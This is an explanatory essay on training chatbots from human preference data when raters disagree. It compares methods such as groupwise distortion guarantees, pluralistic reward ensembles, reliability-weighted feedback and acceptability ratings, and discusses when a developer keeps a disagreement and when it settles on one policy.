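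A chatbot that knows something about its users can avoid part of the conflict by giving different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that trains one model for several groups, even if they overlap. It aims to ensure that within each group, no single fixed mixture of answers would beat what the model gives its members. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got roughly 93% of the benefit that the best fixed choice for that group would have given it (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (1.28).

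The method requires information about which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. Collecting this information is easy to justify when users choose a setting, but much harder to justify when the developer infers their income or religion from old conversations. The method also requires enough data from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of users, 10,000 comparisons will include only about 500 from its members.

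Training a separate model for each group is simpler, but it divides the data further. Ali and colleagues compared models trained on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's, and training on liberals' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives'. Both differences are small compared with the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings. People also disagreed a good deal within each group, with chance-corrected agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model for "conservatives" would still have to combine conflicting ratings. The study didn't test whether members of each group preferred their own group's model.

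In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models, without naming any groups, so that the weighted share of models preferring an answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the circular example, three models ranking the answers ABC, BCA and CAB would match every vote exactly. Across four datasets, two to four models matched the raters' votes better than any single fixed ranking could. A fixed ranking is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also express a 60–40 split through the size of the gap between two answers' scores. Unlike that model, the ensemble provides a set of consistent viewpoints. The developer can use these to train several chatbots, then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random for each request.

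Each extra reward model must be trained, and each chatbot built from it must be trained and stored separately. The viewpoints also may not belong to any real group, since many different combinations of people would produce the same vote shares.

### When to keep a disagreement

A developer should correct mistakes but keep disagreements between raters who had the facts and still wanted different things. The votes alone often can't separate the two, a problem that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges in its own data. Suppose everybody prefers the same answer, but each rater picks the other one by mistake 15% of the time. Three raters will split two to one on 38% of pairs. With 20 raters, mistakes alone would produce a split of 12 to 8 or closer on less than 1% of pairs.

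Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat disagreement mainly as error and assume that each comparison has a true answer. Their method alternates between estimating that answer and estimating each rater's reliability, then gives disputed pairs less weight in training. If raters are equally reliable, a three-to-two vote counts about 58% as much as a unanimous one. On MultiPref, the method raised a Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

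This approach makes sense for the tenant's deadline, but for career advice it would tend to make people who consistently prefer blunt answers look unreliable, because most raters disagree with them. The method also reclassified many pairs as ties and left them out of training. The share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% to 29%. Arena-Hard might not reveal harm to people with minority preferences, because its judging prompt named a winner as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Removing inconsistent raters carries a similar risk. Ghafouri and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency varies gradually, with no clear line between good and bad raters.

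Raters sometimes disagree because they are made to choose a single answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a request as acceptable or not. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. On 79% of 107 requests, at least two answers won approval from two of the three people who judged them, so picking a single winner would have discarded acceptable answers.

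The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have given the same result for about 80% of the requests. The written reasons are more persuasive because they show that people had sensible local or practical grounds for accepting some of the discarded answers. Asking which answers are acceptable before asking which is best takes little extra effort, and it prevents the developer from training the chatbot to avoid a good answer.

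The cause of a disagreement usually suggests what to do about it. If raters split over length, the developer can let users set the length. If the request was unclear, the developer can reward answers that ask what the user meant or cover both readings. Benchmarks may discourage models from asking, though. In WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge, Zhang and colleagues found six unclear requests where one of the models had asked for clarification, and that model lost on five of them.

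Other disputes, such as whether the chatbot should answer a dangerous request, need a single decision. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting judges' opinions. A developer can likewise train on one policy while keeping the individual votes and the raters' reasons. If it later changes the policy, it can see which old labels to reconsider.
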